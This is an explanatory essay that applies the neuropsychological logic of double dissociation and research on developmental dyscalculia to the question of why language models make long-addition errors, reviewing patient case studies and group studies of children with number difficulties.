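# Double dissociation, developmental dyscalculia and the causes of arithmetic failures in AI systems

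## What is a double dissociation, and why apply it to an AI system that cannot add?

A double dissociation is a pair of cases in which one person is worse at task A than at task B, and another is worse at B than at A. Neuropsychologists use such pairs as evidence that two abilities depend on separate mechanisms. They have studied developmental dyscalculia in this way, a severe and lasting difficulty in learning number and arithmetic that low general ability or poor schooling does not explain. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, present a puzzle that looks similar, because some of them do advanced mathematics and still get a long addition wrong.

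The errors are easy to produce. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to add two random numbers of equal length and write only the answer, with 100 problems at every length from one digit to a hundred. Every model's accuracy dropped well below 100% as the numbers got longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed accurate only when it could run computer code, because a short script then usually did the sum. The models were mostly from 2025, the year systems from Google and OpenAI won medals at international mathematics competitions. Newer models may well do better, but in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), three checkpoints (saved versions of a model) still got between a quarter and about a third of one class of additions wrong.

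A model that fails at addition may have a domain-specific deficit, which affects only one kind of content, here number. Alternatively, it may have a domain-general deficit, which affects something many tasks need, such as working memory (holding a few items in mind while using them) or reliability over many steps. Unreliability is a plausible cause, because a process that makes an error in one of every hundred steps will finish a fifty-step task without error only about 60% of the time, whatever the task. Addition would then just be where errors are easiest to catch, since anyone with a calculator can check the answer.

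It matters which of these is true because a calculator can get around a narrow fault in arithmetic, but a general fault will also cause errors in long contracts and computer programs, where nobody has the correct answers to check against. Bie and colleagues think that tools or targeted training could probably fix the arithmetic. They are interested in addition mainly as a way to find weaknesses that nobody can list in advance.

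An obvious check is to give a model a task that is as long and repetitive as addition but has no numbers. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) does roughly this, plotting accuracy against length for integer addition and a letter-replacement task. But a model that failed at addition and succeeded at letter replacement would still be only one case, and arguing from one case has a well-known problem.

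### Why one case is not enough

A single dissociation is a case in which one ability is impaired and another is spared, or much less impaired. Butterworth, in *Developmental Dyscalculia*, describes "Charles", an intelligent and industrious graduate of 30 who could not do two-digit subtraction at all and relied on his fingers for very simple problems. A case like his does not by itself show that number has its own mechanism and that his is faulty, because damage to a more general mechanism can look specific when one task is more demanding than another.

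Suppose that all mental work draws on one general resource. Task A needs 80 units of it and task B needs 40.

| Units the person has | Task A (needs 80) | Task B (needs 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 60 | fails | succeeds |
| 30 | fails | fails |

The person with 60 units fails A because A needs more of the resource than B does, although the result looks like a specific deficit in A. No row could show a person who succeeds at A and fails at B, because anyone with the 80 units needed for A also has the 40 needed for B. If such a person turns up, the two people must differ in something besides how much of this resource they have, and the single-resource explanation of the first case no longer holds.

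In *Double Dissociation*, Davies (2010) cites the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice's example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. This would not justify proposing separate mechanisms for common and rare words, because rare words are harder. Shallice calls a pattern that difficulty alone can produce a "resource artefact".

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term double dissociation in 1955 to address a problem in interpreting the effects of brain damage. Damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. If the ability to tell them apart by touch survives the same damage, sight may depend on its own region, or it may just be more vulnerable to damage than touch. Teuber proposed looking for damage elsewhere in the brain that impairs touch and spares sight. His definition required the two patients to have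 injuries in different places. Cognitive neuropsychologists, who study the organisation of the mind more than that of the brain, later dropped that condition and required only that the patients show opposite patterns of performance.

Memory research in the 1960s shows how important the second case is. After surgery on the temporal lobes, a patient known as HM could no longer commit new events to long-term memory, though he could still repeat six digits back. The dominant theory could explain this, because it held that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory. Long-term storage would therefore need everything that short-term storage needs and more, much as task A needs B's 40 units and another 40. Then Elizabeth Warrington told Shallice about KF, who could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. Davies reports that Shallice first responded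 that this was theoretically impossible. Warrington and Shallice later published the case, which shifted support towards models with a second route into long-term memory.

Butterworth describes two patients who together show a double dissociation between number and language. CG had lost the ability to read but otherwise performed normally on all language tests, yet could count only to four and could do nothing with larger numbers. IH did single- and multi-digit calculations almost flawlessly, but scored at chance on understanding spoken words and close to zero on most naming tests. Patients like IH are much rarer than patients like CG, but without them, cases like CG's could be explained by arithmetic being more fragile than language.

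Real scores come in degrees, and this opens a gap in the simple definition. Say that one patient scores 90 on task A and 60 on task B, and another scores 20 on A and 40 on B. Their patterns are opposite. Yet the patient with the 90 beats the other on both tasks, and a single resource can account for that if A withstands mild damage and collapses under severe damage while B declines steadily. To exclude it, as Davies explains, the patients have to cross over on each task, so that one does better than the other at A and worse at B. (Even a crossover leaves some explanations standing, such as two shared mechanisms on which the tasks draw in different proportions.)

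A language model that proves theorems but gets additions wrong is so far only a single dissociation. A shortage of some general resource could still explain it. Such a shortage should affect the more demanding task first, and for a language model that may well be long addition, even though people find it easier than proving theorems. Adding two 75-digit numbers allows no slip in any column, whereas a slip in a proof can often be found and repaired. Finding a second model with the opposite profile, accurate on long additions and poor at the tasks the first handles well, would make the pattern much harder to explain by a general shortage.

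### What a language model is

A language model is a program that continues text. A fixed procedure first splits the text into tokens, which the model reads or writes as single units. A token may be a word, part of a word or, in a number, often one to three digits. According to Bie and colleagues, GPT-5's procedure groups digits in threes from the left, while Google's Gemma 3 takes every digit separately. GPT-5 therefore splits 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7, and 765432 into 765 and 432. Anyone adding these numbers on paper would line up the final 7 with the final 2. But the 7 is a token by itself and the 2 is part of 432, so the model has to recover the columns somehow before it can add the numbers.

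The model consists mostly of parameters, typically billions of numbers, which determine the probability it gives each possible next token. The parameters start out random. During training, a program runs the model on a stretch of text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The program repeats this over an enormous quantity of web pages, books and computer code. A later stage, post-training, uses example answers and feedback to turn the model into an assistant.

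A language model learns arithmetic by learning to predict text, and nobody programs in a rule for carrying the one. If "7 times 8 is" usually comes before "56" in the training text, the parameters will come to favour 56. If a general method of addition improves the predictions, training may find that method or a rough substitute for it. This explains how a computer program can be bad at sums. The computer correctly carries out billions of multiplications and additions to produce each token, but none of them is the sum that the user typed in.

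A model uses one set of parameters for all its tasks. Its designers do not usually reserve one part for numbers and another for French, but training may produce some such division, and a dissociation is largely meant to show whether it has. The model also writes its answer from left to right. The first digit of a sum can depend on the last column, since 444 + 555 is 999 and 445 + 555 is 1000. A person adding on paper starts from the right and handles each carry in turn, but a model that writes only the answer has to work out every carry before it produces its first token.

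Researchers can also disable chosen parts of a trained model, an experiment no surgeon could perform on a person's brain. In this procedure, called ablation, they might set the output of those parts to zero or replace it with an average value, then repeat the tests to see which abilities suffer. They know exactly what they removed and can restore it afterwards. Teuber wanted two injuries in different places, and ablation produces them far more precisely than strokes and missile wounds do.

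### Damage and development

CG and IH had acquired deficits, and so does an ablated model, because the damage came after the skill was learned. Dyscalculia is a developmental deficit, which arises while a child is learning. CISMeF's *Developmental learning disorder with impairment in mathematics* reproduces the definition in ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, which rules out the diagnosis if a neurological disorder, impaired sight or hearing, or a lack of available education accounts for the difficulty. The last exclusion is hard to apply to a language model, because forty-digit additions are presumably rare on web pages, and a model that does them badly may have had the equivalent of poor schooling.

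Developmental dyslexia is the corresponding condition in reading: a severe, lasting difficulty in learning to read that low general ability or poor schooling does not explain. However, the International Dyslexia Association's *2025 Dyslexia Definition Project* (2025) dropped all reference to other cognitive abilities, because difficulties with reading words occur across many cognitive profiles. In SASC's (2025) definition of dyscalculia for British assessors, the most common impairment is in processing numerical magnitudes, but some people have equally disabling difficulties with mathematics for other reasons. Possible causes include problems with language and working memory. Whether the cause is narrow or general is therefore still an open question in people too.

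The logic of double dissociation extends naturally from injured adults to such children. If an injury can destroy one component of the mind, perhaps a child can fail to develop one. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith (2002), in *Are developmental disorders like cases of adult brain damage?*, objected that this assumes what they call residual normality, meaning that the rest of a system develops normally around a developmental deficit. They tested the assumption on small artificial neural networks that learned to read words or form English past tenses. Damage before training could have very different effects from damage afterwards, and in simple networks the undamaged parts compensated or changed, so they no longer matched those of a normal network. *How connectionist simulations fail to account for developmental disorders in children* (2003) replied that there is no evidence of such abnormal organisation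 in any actual developmental disorder. Butterworth has a related reservation about CG and IH, which is that even if number and language are separate in the adult brain, a child may need number words to acquire a sense of number.

The ordinary arithmetic errors of a language model resemble the developmental kind. GPT-5 was not damaged after it learned to add. Whatever is wrong with its addition arose during training, while its other abilities were forming in the same parameters. The analogy is limited, since Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith's networks were tiny compared with a modern language model, and no published study seems to have applied the methods of dyscalculia research to the errors of an AI system that has not been tampered with. Still, it is a reason to interpret ablation results carefully. If disabling part of a model ruins its addition but not its language, then the trained model depends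 on that part more for addition than for language, but that part need not be the cause of the intact model's addition errors.

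## Which parts of arithmetic come apart in people with dyscalculia?

To work out 38 × 7 on paper, a person has to read the digits correctly (number reading), remember that 7 × 8 is 56 and 7 × 3 is 21 (number facts), and know to write the 6 in the units column and carry the 5 (calculation procedures, which also include aligning columns). A wrong answer sometimes shows which of these failed.

| What fails | What the person does | Answer to 38 × 7 |
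|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Reads, recalls and carries correctly | 266 |
| Number reading | Reads 38 as 32, then multiplies correctly | 224 |
| Number facts | Takes 7 × 8 to be 54, then carries correctly | 264 |
| Calculation procedures | Knows both products but writes them side by side | 2156 |

In the 1980s, the neuropsychologist Michael McCloskey and his colleagues based this division on studies of adults with brain damage. Some, for example, could no longer read numbers aloud but still knew which of two numbers was larger. Christine Temple then asked whether the same parts can fail separately in people who have had trouble with arithmetic since childhood.

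### Facts and procedures

In 1991 Temple described two people with developmental dyscalculia, SW and HM (not the memory patient with the same initials). SW knew number facts but could not carry out calculation procedures, while HM showed the opposite pattern. Both handled numbers themselves accurately, so misreading digits does not explain their errors.

Together, SW and HM contradict any theory in which children learn arithmetic in one fixed sequence of stages. If children had to learn facts before procedures, a child who got stuck after the first stage would look like SW, but nobody could look like HM, who learned procedures without mastering the facts. If procedures had to come first, HM's profile would be possible but SW's would not. Learning facts could still help a child learn procedures, and vice versa. HM's profile only requires that a child can carry out procedures using answers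 from some other source, such as counting.

Procedures can also fail at a single step. *The residual calculation abilities of a patient with severe aphasia* describes a woman who had lost much of her language through brain damage. She could still add and subtract fairly well, but she could no longer borrow. In each column she subtracted the smaller digit from the larger, whichever was on top, so 52 − 38 would come out as 26. Children often make the same mistake when learning to subtract.

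Other developmental cases also involve poor knowledge of arithmetic facts. Slade and Russell described four patients with dyscalculia who were worst at multiplication and traced this to a poor grasp of the times tables. But according to Butterworth, most children with dyscalculia have problems with both facts and procedures. SW and HM show that these problems can occur separately, even though they usually occur together.

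The cause of HM's difficulty is less clear. In 1983, Temple and John Marshall had published a case of developmental phonological dyslexia in someone also called HM, probably the same person. People with phonological dyslexia can read familiar words but struggle to sound out unfamiliar or invented ones. Children usually learn the times tables by reciting them, so someone who has trouble storing the sounds of words might well have trouble storing "seven eights are fifty-six". HM's difficulty with arithmetic facts would then result from a verbal deficit rather than a problem specific to number.

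*Digit Dyslexia* (Temple, 1989) summarises an earlier comparison by Byron Rourke that loosely fits this idea. Among children with dyscalculia, good readers misaligned columns and left out whole steps, whereas poor readers had problems with their tables. But the poor readers also had trouble recalling procedures, so the match with SW and HM is far from exact.

Poor working memory is another possible explanation for difficulty learning number facts. According to Butterworth, the psychologist David Geary argues that a child stores a number fact only if the problem and its answer are in working memory at the same time. A child who counts slowly or forgets quickly would forget the 7 and the 8 before reaching 56, and so would not learn to associate them. Temple and Sherwood tested this in 2002 with ten children aged 11 to 12 who had number-fact difficulties. They measured how many digits the children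 could repeat forwards and backwards, how many words they could repeat, and how long a sequence of tapped blocks they could copy. The children did no worse than the comparison group on any of these tests, and their scores did not correlate with arithmetic ability.

That is evidence against a large working-memory deficit, although a sample of ten could easily miss a moderate one. It does little to weaken the verbal explanation of HM, because repeating a list immediately is a different task from learning a rhyme and remembering it a year later.

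### Right structure, wrong digits

Temple's 1989 case study describes Paul, an eleven-year-old who had trouble reading numbers but read words at the level expected for his age. He could read irregularly spelled words such as "colonel" and "choir", and could sound out long words he had never seen. Temple had him read a list of 40 numbers of one to four digits aloud twice, and he got 36 of the 80 readings wrong. He read 1 as "nine", 34 as "seventy-six" and 9172 as "six thousand, six hundred and seventy-two".

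Paul got the structure of the number right in 30 of his 36 errors. He would read a four-digit number as so many thousand, so many hundred and so on, but get some of the digits wrong. When he misread a teen, he always said another teen, such as "eighteen" for 17. Temple called the condition digit dyslexia. In McCloskey's terms, Paul could build the frame of a number but often put the wrong word into a slot.

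His error rate per digit hardly depended on how long the number was. In four-digit numbers he misread about 18% of the digits. If those errors were independent, he would have read about 45% of such numbers correctly, and he read 8 out of 20 (40%) correctly. A fault in handling single digits is therefore enough to explain his trouble with long numbers.

Paul could repeat only two digits, so Temple had to show that poor memory was not causing his errors with numbers. She dictated strings of digits and matching strings of letters. With strings of up to three items, he wrote 28 of 30 letter strings correctly but only 16 of 30 digit strings. She also had him read numbers spelled out as words, which he should have found easy. He got 33 of 80 right, reading "nine" as "three" and "five" as "six". When she replaced the digits with colours, to make phrases like "white thousand red hundred and grey-green",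 he read 38 of 40 correctly. The colour phrases are as long as the number phrases and stranger, so neither length nor strangeness can explain his failure with numbers.

*Remediation of Arabic Numeral Processing in a Case of Developmental Dyscalculia* reports the opposite pattern in CM, a young man who mostly kept the digits but got the structure wrong. He wrote "nine hundred two thousand seventy" as 92,70, with the 9, 2 and 7 in order but without the placeholder zeros between them. CM made errors mainly when writing numerals, and he and Paul did not take the same tests, so they are less closely matched than SW and HM. Still, the two cases suggest that number reading itself has at least two parts.

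SW and HM show that number reading can be intact when arithmetic facts or procedures are impaired. Completing the double dissociation would require someone who misreads numbers as Paul did but calculates well once the misreading is accounted for. Paul's case can't show whether this is possible, because he had mastered no arithmetical operations and could at most sometimes add small numbers on his fingers.

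### Multiplication and subtraction

Lemer, Dehaene and colleagues (2003), in *Approximate quantities and exact number words*, gave two adults with brain damage the same simple problems, such as 3 × 6 and 9 − 2. BRI was a 45-year-old woman whose dementia was gradually impairing her language. LEC was a 76-year-old woman who had had a bleed in the left parietal lobe, towards the top and back of the brain. Each patient also saw two clouds of dots, each for less than half a second, and judged which had more dots.

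| | Multiplication errors | Subtraction errors | Comparing clouds of dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRI | 42 of 54 | 9 of 54 | Normal |
| LEC | 3 of 54 | 10 of 54 | Near chance |
| 31 healthy adults (average) | 4% | 2% | Mostly correct |

BRI often added instead of multiplying, and answered "nine" to 4 × 5. Multiplication is harder than subtraction for healthy people too, partly because the answers are larger. So Lemer and colleagues also gave her subtractions with the same answers as the multiplications, such as 80 − 8 to match 8 × 9, and she got only four of the 54 wrong.

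Their explanation is that people recite multiplication tables from verbal memory but solve subtractions by manipulating quantities, because nobody learns subtraction tables at school. BRI had lost verbal memory and LEC had lost the sense of quantity. Approximation should need that sense, and the two patients' results support this explanation. When LEC was asked to choose the closer of two wrong answers to an addition, she first refused, saying she couldn't do it, and then worked out the exact sum every time and compared. BRI was wrong 33% of the time when she had to pick the exact answer to the larger additions, but only 5% of the time when she had to pick the nearer of two wrong answers.

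A stricter definition of double dissociation requires each patient to beat the other at one task. LEC was far ahead on multiplication, but BRI was ahead on subtraction by only one problem out of 54, which is effectively a tie. Lemer and colleagues acknowledge that LEC was less impaired overall, and rest their case on the opposite profiles within each patient. Comparing the patients on dots and multiplication gives a much clearer crossover. BRI was normal at comparing quantities but very poor at multiplying, while LEC could multiply but could not reliably tell 36 dots from 72. LEC also had difficulty taking in a whole visual scene, which may have made the dots harder for her, but she did badly with ordinary numerals too.

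So the evidence that verbal memory and the sense of quantity are separate is stronger than the evidence that subtraction depends on the sense of quantity. The evidence for that dependence is that LEC had trouble with both, but one injury can easily damage two unrelated abilities. *Dissociations in numerical abilities revealed by progressive cognitive decline in a patient* (Cappelletti, Kopelman and colleagues, 2005) cites two cases that do not fit. One patient had trouble with subtraction although his handling of quantities was intact, and another had trouble only with addition.

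A developmental case suggests that the operation may matter less than how a person carries it out. Göbel, Terry and colleagues (2022), in *Impaired Arithmetic Fact Retrieval in an Adult with Developmental Dyscalculia*, compared RM, a 19-year-old student, with 18 people her age. She was worse than they were at multiplication but not at subtraction. While she multiplied, her brain scans showed more activity than theirs in regions that people typically use for step-by-step calculation. Göbel and colleagues think she was working out products that others remember. The scans are suggestive at best, because the differences in the regions they had singled out were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. If their interpretation is right, RM resembles HM, and she struggles with multiplication because it is the operation for which most people rely on memory.

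### Does arithmetic as a whole stand apart?

SW and HM support the claim that arithmetic has separate parts, but not the claim that arithmetic as a whole is separate from other abilities. Their profiles would look the same if number facts were ordinary verbal memories and calculation procedures were ordinary sequences of steps, like those of a recipe. HM would then have a general problem with memorising words and SW a general problem with following steps in order, and neither problem would be specific to number. Similarly, if one language model failed at number facts and another at procedures, we still wouldn't know whether the second would also fail to keep track of its position in a long contract.

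Supporting the second claim requires one person who has lost number skills but kept another ability, and another person with the opposite pattern. The best-known pair is CG, who kept most of her language but lost all numbers above four, and IH, who showed the reverse. Lemer and colleagues report that even with four dots or fewer, CG had to point at them and count aloud to say how many there were.

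IH was a retired banker with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what words mean and what things are. Cappelletti and colleagues followed him for about three years. By 1999 he could not name any of the pictures in a standard test, but until March 2000 he made no errors when judging which of two numbers was larger and solved more than 90% of written additions and subtractions.

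His multiplication did get worse. As he lost the tables, he invented other ways to multiply. For 8 × 6 he doubled 6 to get 12 and then added four 12s. For 23 × 35 he wrote 350 twice, added 105 and got 805. Nobody had taught him these methods, and they only work for someone who understands what multiplication is. Cappelletti and colleagues therefore count understanding arithmetical operations as a further part of arithmetic, separate from facts and procedures.

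The detours made him less accurate. His score on written multiplication fell from 69% to 55% and then 48%, while addition stayed at 96% or above. In the last period, nearly half of his errors came from leaving out part of a method or doing it wrong, often because he thought he had finished when he had not. At least part of the trouble was that he had lost arithmetic facts, which turned short problems into long ones and gave him more chances to slip, but anyone who saw only those answers would diagnose a problem with procedures. A narrow deficit can therefore produce errors that look like general unreliability.

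IH was a banker who liked to gamble, so IH's arithmetic may have survived because it was unusually well practised. But Cappelletti and colleagues say they have repeatedly found numbers better preserved than other knowledge in patients with dementia who had no such background. Still, not every patient with semantic dementia keeps arithmetic as IH did.

Reading provides a second comparison. Cappelletti, Kopelman and Butterworth found that IH could read and write number words such as "forty" but had severe difficulty with words such as "candle". Paul showed the opposite pattern in reading. He read most words well but stumbled over number words such as "nine". The comparison is limited because Paul's deficit was developmental and IH's was acquired, and Paul had other weaknesses, including a very short memory span.

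This evidence reasonably suggests that something about number is separate from language in adults, but it doesn't follow that all of arithmetic is lost or spared together. IH lost his times tables as he lost his words, and BRI's multiplication declined too, while addition and subtraction held up much better in both. The part of arithmetic that people store as language seems to be lost along with language. CG and IH had acquired deficits, so their cases cannot show whether a child who never learns arithmetic has a deficit in number alone.

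## Is dyscalculia a narrow deficit or part of a general one?

Butterworth thinks that a child who never learns arithmetic may well have a deficit in number alone. In his view, people are born with a capacity to recognise how many things are in a set, and they build on it to learn arithmetic. He calls this capacity the number module and attributes dyscalculia to its failure to develop normally. Although Temple's cases show that number facts and calculation procedures can fail separately, on this account a child with a poor grasp of what numbers are would have trouble with both. A faulty number module is therefore a candidate for a core deficit, a single basic impairment that causes a whole disorder.

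Butterworth's main evidence comes from very simple tasks. Children with dyscalculia are slow to count a few dots or to choose the larger of two digits. Children can usually do both before they start school, so poor teaching is unlikely to explain the slowness. People normally see that 9 is larger than 2 faster than they see that 9 is larger than 8. Charles, the graduate who could not do two-digit subtraction, was slower with 9 and 2, apparently because he counted from one number to the other. If Butterworth is right, people like Charles should still be able to learn the parts of mathematics that depend less on a sense of number, such as geometry or algebra.

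Other researchers attribute dyscalculia to problems with memory, attention or spatial ability. David Geary argued that children need working memory to store number facts, and noted that children with mathematical difficulties remember about one digit fewer than other children. Butterworth replies that the studies behind this figure took the lowest quarter to third of an age group, which must include many children without dyscalculia, and that a memory test using digits is partly a test of handling numbers. When McLean and Hitch asked children to repeat made-up words instead, those with arithmetic difficulties did as well as the others. Byron Rourke thought the underlying problem was difficulty representing space, which could explain misaligned columns, but Butterworth finds no convincing evidence that poor spatial ability causes dyscalculia by itself.

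Brain scans and twin studies do little to settle the question. Butterworth cites adolescents with poor arithmetic who had less grey matter in the left intraparietal sulcus, a groove towards the back of the brain that is active during number tasks. But Szucs, Devine and colleagues (2013), in *Developmental dyscalculia is related to visuo-spatial memory and inhibition impairment*, point out that working memory, attention and spatial tasks activate the same region, so an abnormality there fits every theory. Butterworth also cites a study in which 58% of the identical twins of people with dyscalculia had it too, against 39% of non-identical twins. This suggests that genes play a role, but they could just as well act on memory.

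### Comparisons with dyslexia

If dyscalculia comes from a general weakness, we might expect children with dyslexia to show some of the same problems. In *Developmental dyscalculia and basic numerical capacities*, Landerl, Bevan and Butterworth (2004) compared a control group with 31 children aged 8 and 9 who had dyscalculia, reading difficulties or both. The children with dyscalculia alone did badly on basic number tasks despite high-average scores for IQ, vocabulary and working memory. The children with reading difficulties alone did slightly worse than the controls, and only when they had to speak. Those with both had the same kind of number problems as the children with dyscalculia alone, and no distinctive ones.

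*Dyslexia and dyscalculia* (Landerl, Fussenegger and colleagues, 2009) repeated the comparison with more children, aged 8 to 10. It also tested phonological awareness, the ability to pick out and manipulate the sounds in words.

| Group | Children | Phonological deficit | Deficit in processing quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 42 | No | No |
| Dyslexia only | 21 | Yes | No |
| Dyscalculia only | 20 | No | Yes |
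| Both | 26 | Yes | Yes |

The middle two rows are a double dissociation between groups, and the last row looks like the sum of the two disorders. Willburger, Fussenegger and colleagues, in *Naming speed in dyslexia and dyscalculia*, found a similar contrast in rapid naming. Children with dyslexia had a general problem with it, while those with dyscalculia had a specific problem with naming quantities. These are group averages, and some children may not fit them.

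Szucs and colleagues' more basic objection is that the 2004 study mainly showed that dyscalculic children compare numbers slowly, which can happen for many reasons. A child with a blurred sense of quantity should have particular trouble when two numbers are close together, so comparing 9 and 8 should slow that child down more than other children. The 2004 study found no such difference. But it found no reliable effect of closeness in the control group either, so it may have had too few children to detect one.

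Szucs and colleagues then tested five theories: number sense, working memory, attention, spatial processing and inhibition (the ability to ignore distracting information). From 1,004 children they selected 12 who were poor at mathematics but had ordinary reading and IQ scores, and matched them with 12 controls. The dyscalculic children were worse at remembering what they had seen and where, but were as good as the controls at repeating words and digits. They were also more easily distracted. In one task the children chose which of two digits was in larger type and had to ignore the digits' values. The values affected the dyscalculic children more than the controls. This is hard to explain if dyscalculic children have a weak sense of number, because a child who barely registers that 8 is more than 1 should find the values easy to ignore.

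The two groups were almost equally good at choosing the larger of two sets of dots. Both got about 97% right when the sets were very different and 94% when they were more alike. With scores this high, the task may have been too easy to reveal a moderate weakness. Szucs and colleagues argue that the large number of trials made up for the small number of children. More trials make each child's score more accurate but don't make 12 children more representative of everyone with dyscalculia.

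The same children could have both a narrow number deficit and a more general one. *Impaired large numerosity estimation and intact subitizing in developmental dyscalculia* reports that children with dyscalculia were poor at estimating large numbers of dots and also at visuo-spatial memory. The two scores did not correlate across children, so poor memory is unlikely to have caused their poor estimates.

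### A comparison with a million simulated children

Researchers who compare dyscalculic children with controls can find a difference even when the dyscalculic children have no special deficit. Suppose that skill at comparing digits has a correlation of 0.3 with mathematics scores across all children. (A correlation of 0 means that two scores have no linear relationship, and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly.) The lowest tenth in mathematics will average about 1.75 standard deviations below the mean, where a standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. They should therefore average about 0.3 × 1.75, or half a standard deviation, below the mean at comparing digits. A researcher would find a "deficit", but it would come entirely from a correlation that holds for children of every ability.

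In *No evidence for a core deficit in developmental dyscalculia*, Mammarella, Toffalini and colleagues (2021) worked out how large a difference to expect from such correlations alone.

1. They tested 1,303 Italian schoolchildren on mathematics, reading, reasoning, comparing sets of dots, judging whether a digit was above or below 5, and four kinds of memory.
2. They picked out 47 children who were in the lowest tenth for mathematics but not far below average in reading or reasoning. Their 895 controls were not far below average in any of the three. "Far below" meant more than one standard deviation. For each number and memory measure, they calculated the gap between the groups.
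3. They set the 47 aside and calculated the correlations between all the measures in the remaining children. A program then generated a million imaginary children whose scores had the same correlations and similarly shaped distributions.
4. They applied the same cut-offs to the imaginary children, calculated the gaps again and compared them with the real ones.

If the 47 children had a core deficit that other children lack, at least one of the real gaps should have been much larger than its simulated counterpart. None was. The real gaps were all below 0.7 standard deviations and never differed from the simulated ones by more than 0.25. Taking all the measures together, the data were more than 10,000 times as probable if the 47 were just the low end of the ordinary range as they were if the group had core deficits. (The method needs only test scores from a population, so researchers could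 also try it on AI models.)

The measures were also poor at identifying individual children. Each had less than a 70% chance of ranking a randomly chosen child from the 47 as worse than a randomly chosen control, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy at judging digits came closest to looking like a core deficit, but nearly all the children found that task easy, so it could distinguish only the very weakest.

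This is strong evidence against one large deficit that all such children share. It counts equally against poor memory and a faulty number module as the core deficit. It does not show that the causes of poor arithmetic are general, because number sense could vary smoothly across all children and still be a narrow ability that matters for arithmetic.

The method could also miss a small group with a severe deficit, as Mammarella and colleagues acknowledge. If five of the 47 children were two standard deviations worse at comparing quantities than the simulation predicted, the group average would move by only about 0.2 standard deviations. The children were also selected for doing badly in one round of testing, not for having a clinical diagnosis, which normally requires difficulties that persist despite help.

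### Severe dyscalculia

Decarli, Sella and colleagues (2023) studied more severe cases in *Severe Developmental Dyscalculia Is Characterized by Core Deficits*. From 247 children seen at a clinic for learning difficulties, they selected 58 who scored at least two standard deviations below average in mathematics (about the lowest 2%) but had IQs in the normal range. The 42 controls came from the same clinic, had average mathematics scores, and resembled the dyscalculic group in age, IQ and visuo-spatial memory.

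| Task | Dyscalculia | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the larger of two digits | 0.99 seconds | 0.75 seconds |
| Judging whether three digits are in ascending order | 2.23 seconds | 1.71 seconds |
| Placing a number on a line from 0 to 1,000 | Off by 96 | Off by 67 |
| Judging whether two sets of dots, one shown after the other, are equal in number (4 to 7 dots) | 63% correct | 72% correct |
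| Choosing the larger of two sets of dots shown together | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Digit comparison and the fourth task together separated the groups fairly well. They scored 84% on the measure for which Mammarella and colleagues never reached 70%, and digit comparison alone scored 82%.

The evidence is therefore stronger for a problem with written digits than for a problem with quantities themselves. The evidence on digits is good, but the dyscalculic children were less accurate with dots only when they had to remember one set while looking at another. Decarli and colleagues suggest that this task was more sensitive because it was more demanding. But a task that demands more memory is a less pure test of number sense, even when the groups have similar scores on a separate memory test.

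Decarli and colleagues think they got a different answer from Mammarella's group because they used a stricter threshold and a fuller assessment of mathematics. That is plausible, but a stricter threshold also selects groups that are further apart in mathematics, which widens the gap in any ability correlated with it. Their two groups were nearly three standard deviations apart in mathematics, so a correlation of about 0.35 between mathematics and digit comparison would be enough to produce the gap of about one standard deviation they found in digit-comparison speed. They did not compare their results with a simulated population, so it remains unclear whether severe dyscalculia is a separate condition or the far end of the ordinary range. They do show that children can be very poor at mathematics and slow at comparing digits while having average general abilities.

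A much larger survey suggests how both studies could be right. *Developmental Dyscalculia in Relation to Individual Differences in Mathematical Abilities* (Dowker, 2024) describes a Cuban study of 11,652 schoolchildren. About 3.4% had deficits in basic number skills, such as seeing the number of dots at a glance, and almost all of these children also had trouble calculating. Another 9.35% had trouble calculating but no such basic deficit. The children with the basic deficit tended to have more severe calculation problems. A faulty sense of number may therefore be enough to cause trouble with arithmetic, yet be absent in nearly three-quarters of the children who have such trouble. A study of severe cases would then find the deficit more easily than a study of the lowest tenth.

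### How selection affects the answer

A tenth of 1,303 children is about 130, yet Mammarella and colleagues' dyscalculia group had only 47. Most of the others were presumably excluded because they were also poor at reading or reasoning. Such exclusions are normal, since researchers studying dyscalculia do not want children whose real problem is something else. But they leave the typical child with very low mathematics scores out of the study.

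Suppose 100 children are very poor at mathematics, 40 because of a weak sense of number and 60 because of a language problem that also makes them poor readers. A researcher who excludes poor readers is left with the first 40, and will find that children with dyscalculia have a weak sense of number and normal language. That is true of the 40, but the researcher was certain to find normal language because excluding poor readers removed every child with a language problem.

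A meta-analysis that Dowker describes combined 34 studies, with 680 children who had mathematical difficulties and 1,565 who did not. The children with difficulties were worse at calculation, number facts, number sense and visuo-spatial memory, but not at reading. The reading result is weak evidence for a narrow deficit because, as Dowker notes, the analysis excluded children with reading disabilities.

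Matching can hide a difference in the same way. Before Decarli and colleagues matched their groups, the 53 potential controls had better visuo-spatial memory than the dyscalculic children. They removed the controls with the best memory, one at a time, until the difference had nearly disappeared. This was a sensible way to test whether number problems remain when memory is similar, and they do. But the final groups cannot show whether poor memory also contributes to dyscalculia, as Szucs and colleagues had proposed. Sella, who worked on the study, acknowledges in *Core Numerical Deficits in Severe Developmental Dyscalculia* (2025) that affected children might also have general deficits.

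Lenient thresholds can instead hide a narrow deficit among other problems. According to Butterworth, some studies included everyone in the lowest 35% for mathematics. A group like that will contain children who missed lessons, had poor teaching or were anxious, and may contain only a few with the narrow deficit.

Findings also depend on where researchers recruit the children. In *A novel approach to subtypes of developmental dyscalculia*, Pedemonte, Watson and colleagues studied 75 children at a dyslexia centre. Clinicians judged that 50 of them had some difficulty with mathematics, but only 10 of the 50 had trouble with basic concepts such as number and magnitude. From this sample alone, one would probably conclude that a faulty sense of number is a minor cause of mathematical difficulties.

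*Mathematical skills in deaf and hard-of-hearing children* (2026) still attributes inconsistent findings to the lack of a universally accepted definition of dyscalculia. A narrow definition tends to produce evidence of a narrow deficit, so how a study selects its participants deserves as much attention as its results.

### Separate disorders that occur together

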